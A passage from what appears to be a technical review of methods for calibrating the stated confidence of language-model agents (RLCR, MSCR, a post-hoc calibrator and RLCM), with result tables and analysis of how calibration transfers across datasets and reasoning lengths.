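| Qwen2.5-3B, RLCR | 22.3% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MSCR | 45.5% | 0.303 | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, correctness only | 61.1% | 0.363 | 40.7% | 0.441 | 0.776 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 65.2% | 0.221 | 24.4% | 0.050 | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MSCR | 69.3% | 0.238 | 40.9% | 0.150 | 0.837 |

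RLCR has by far the best calibration on SimpleQA Verified, but its accuracy is 14 to 16 points lower than with a reward for correctness alone. The likely explanation for both is that the agents often gave up and wrote a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which is easy to calibrate. RLCR rewards an honest attempt more than giving up, but the expected difference is only 0.04 when the chance of being right is 0.2.

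The results for the 7-billion-parameter agent are more worrying. With RLCR, it was more accurate than the correctness-only agent on Natural Questions, so a developer who tested only on that dataset would have missed the problem. It was 6 points less accurate on HotpotQA and 16 points less accurate on the new questions. It seems to have given up more often as the questions became less familiar, yet its calibration appeared to transfer very well when measured by ECE.

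MSCR avoids the problem by making correctness worth more. A right answer earns 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²), and a wrong one earns −β₂q². It is less new than it looks. If the two weights both equal β, this is the same as

(1 + β) × [correctness − (β / (1 + β))(q − correctness)²],

which is RLCR with a smaller penalty, multiplied by a constant. With β = 0.5 the penalty has a weight of one third, the same as in another version that Xuan and colleagues tested as a rival to MSCR. If the weights differ, MSCR is no longer a proper scoring rule. With β₁ twice β₂, for example, the model does best by stating 0.67 for an answer that has a 0.5 chance of being right. The useful lesson is probably just that the penalty should be small compared with the reward for being right.

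The MSCR agents' ranking carried over well, but their overall level of confidence is less impressive. The 3-billion-parameter agent averaged about 37% accuracy across its two training datasets and also scored 37% on SimpleQA Verified. If it had stated a confidence of 0.37 every time, its ECE on SimpleQA Verified would have been close to 0 instead of 0.192. Its Brier score of 0.191 is still better than the 0.23 it would have had with that constant confidence.

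The scores also suggest that the agents use hardly any intermediate confidence values. For nearly every agent trained with a confidence reward, the Brier score and ECE are almost identical (0.191 and 0.192 in this case). The two scores match when almost every confidence is close to 0 or 1, because the squared and absolute errors are then nearly equal. These agents seem to have learned to say whether an answer is right, but learned little about estimating how likely it is to be right.

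Xuan and colleagues also replaced the offline Wikipedia with a live web search, which raised accuracy on SimpleQA Verified to between 70% and 85%. They report that the MSCR agents were still better calibrated than those rewarded only for correctness. The generalization to mathematics mentioned in their abstract isn't evidence of transfer, because it seems to come from a separate agent trained on mathematics with the same reward.

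### A calibrator added to a finished agent

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, predict whether an agent has succeeded without modifying the agent. They record the probability of every token the agent writes and summarize these probabilities in 48 numbers. The numbers describe how the probabilities change from step to step, how unstable they are within a step, what they look like in the first and last steps, and how long the run was. A logistic regression, simple enough to train on a few hundred runs, converts the numbers into a confidence score.

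The table compares this calibrator, trained on one dataset and applied unchanged to others, with one trained on the test dataset itself. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of very hard expert questions, and StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning.

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE: transferred | ECE: trained on test dataset | AUROC: transferred | AUROC: trained on test dataset |
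| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH-500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

Zhang and colleagues partly attribute this to answer format. MMLU-Pro is multiple choice and StrategyQA is yes-or-no, so both end in a short choice, and transfer between them was excellent. But difficulty explains the failures at least as well. The two large errors are on GPQA and HLE, where the agent's raw token probabilities were also far too high (by 0.42 and 0.69, compared with 0.10 on SimpleQA). On HLE, the transferred calibrator ranked the runs as well as the one trained there, but its ECE was 16 times as high because it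 had not learned that almost all of them would fail.

Training on more varied data lowered ECE. A calibrator trained on seven datasets had an ECE of 0.118 on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that was held out of its training, compared with about 0.26 for calibrators trained on a single domain and 0.142 for one trained on GAIA itself. But its Brier score was 0.245, only slightly better than the 0.25 that stating 0.5 every time scores on any dataset, so the low ECE mostly means that its average confidence was close to the average accuracy.

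Since the calibrator can't change the agent's answers, it can't teach the agent to give up, but it does need access to token probabilities.

### Length as a sign of doubt

This calibrator uses the length of the run as one of its inputs, and a model trained with a confidence reward could learn to do the same. Length is a reasonable signal in mathematics, where long solutions are more often wrong because a model tends to finish easy problems quickly and try one approach after another on hard ones.

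Length would be a misleading signal wherever a longer response isn't more likely to be wrong, as in the earlier example of brief wrong answers about obscure dates. An agent's run may be long because information on a website took a long time to find, and a legal analysis may be long because it is thorough. This risk is inferred from how the training works, as no experiment described here shows that a model trained with a confidence reward relies on length.

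Limiting reasoning length could cause the same problem even if the subject stays the same. The same hypothetical model correctly gives a confidence of 0.8 after short solutions and 0.4 after long ones. Suppose that half of all problems need a long solution, and that a user caps the model's reasoning at the length of a short solution to save money, which lowers its accuracy on the hard half to 20%. The model now gives a confidence of 0.8 on every problem because all its solutions are short, but its overall accuracy is 50%.

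### Rewarding confidence along the way

One remedy is to train confidence at many points in the reasoning, so that the model also learns to judge unfinished work. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called RLCM in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*. They cut a mathematical solution off at several points. At each cut, they force the model to answer immediately, four times, and record the share of right answers. A small probe learns to predict that share from the model's internal state at the cut.

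The reward for the full solution is 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, plus 0.1 times a margin. The margin is the probe's average confidence at cuts where at least half of the forced answers were right, minus its average confidence at the other cuts. For example, if the shares of right answers at four cuts are 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and the probe's confidences are 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the margin is 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45, and a right final answer gets a reward of 1.045. The margin term encourages the model to reason in ways that make good and bad intermediate states easier for the probe to tell apart.

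Wang and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on mathematics and tested it on programming (LiveCodeBench), logic (LogiQA) and science (GPQA).

| Training | Source of confidence | Programming: accuracy | Programming: ECE | Logic: accuracy | Logic: ECE | Science: accuracy | Science: ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | probe | 32.6% | 0.182 | 47.8% | 0.336 | 28.0% | 0.263 |
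| Correctness only | probe | 38.0% | 0.130 | 49.0% | 0.154 | 36.0% | 0.054 |
| RLCR | written | 36.1% | 0.218 | 49.5% | 0.404 | 17.3% | 0.517 |
| RLCM | probe | 38.9% | 0.051 | 49.7% | 0.145 | 37.1% | 0.044 |

RLCM has the lowest ECE on all three subjects, but its confidence comes from the probe rather than from what the model writes. The comparison with RLCR therefore changes both the reward and the way confidence is obtained. RLCR's accuracy of 17.3% on GPQA is also below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Perhaps many of its answers were in a form that the program couldn't read.

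The second row is a fairer comparison because its model also has a probe, which Wang and colleagues trained afterwards on solutions to 80 problems. RLCM's advantage over this model is large on programming but only about 0.01 on logic and science. The good results on those two subjects seem to come mostly from using a probe on a model that reasons at length, rather than from the new reward.

The probes' confidence also tracked changes in difficulty much better than written confidence has. Average confidence can be calculated exactly because Wang and colleagues report how much of the ECE is overconfidence. Across the three new subjects and five mathematics sets, RLCM's average confidence rises by about 6 points for every 10 points of accuracy, compared with about 2 for the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA. The correctness-only model's probe also shows a rise of about 6 points, so again the new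 reward doesn't explain the improvement. A constant confidence of 0.62, RLCM's average accuracy on mathematics, would have given an ECE of about 0.23 on programming, 0.12 on logic and 0.25 on science. RLCM's ECE is well below these figures on programming and science, but not on logic. Without AUROC figures for these subjects, it is hard to say how well RLCM's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

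These probes did far better than those trained by Damani et al. and Bani-Harouni et al., which mostly failed on new subjects. These probes may have done better because their training data covered many stages of the same solution, both before and after the model had worked out the answer.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length by forcing answers at a range of token limits. RLCM had the lowest ECE, averaged over the five mathematics sets, at almost every limit. Its training had prepared it for this test, since it included solutions cut off in the same way and all of the problems were mathematics. The training also capped solutions at 8,000 tokens, so good calibration at shorter limits may not carry over to a model that reasons for 30,000.

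The main HotpotQA experiment with RLCR is an even weaker test of whether calibration carries over when output length changes, because the model's outputs were only about a fifth longer on the other datasets than on HotpotQA.
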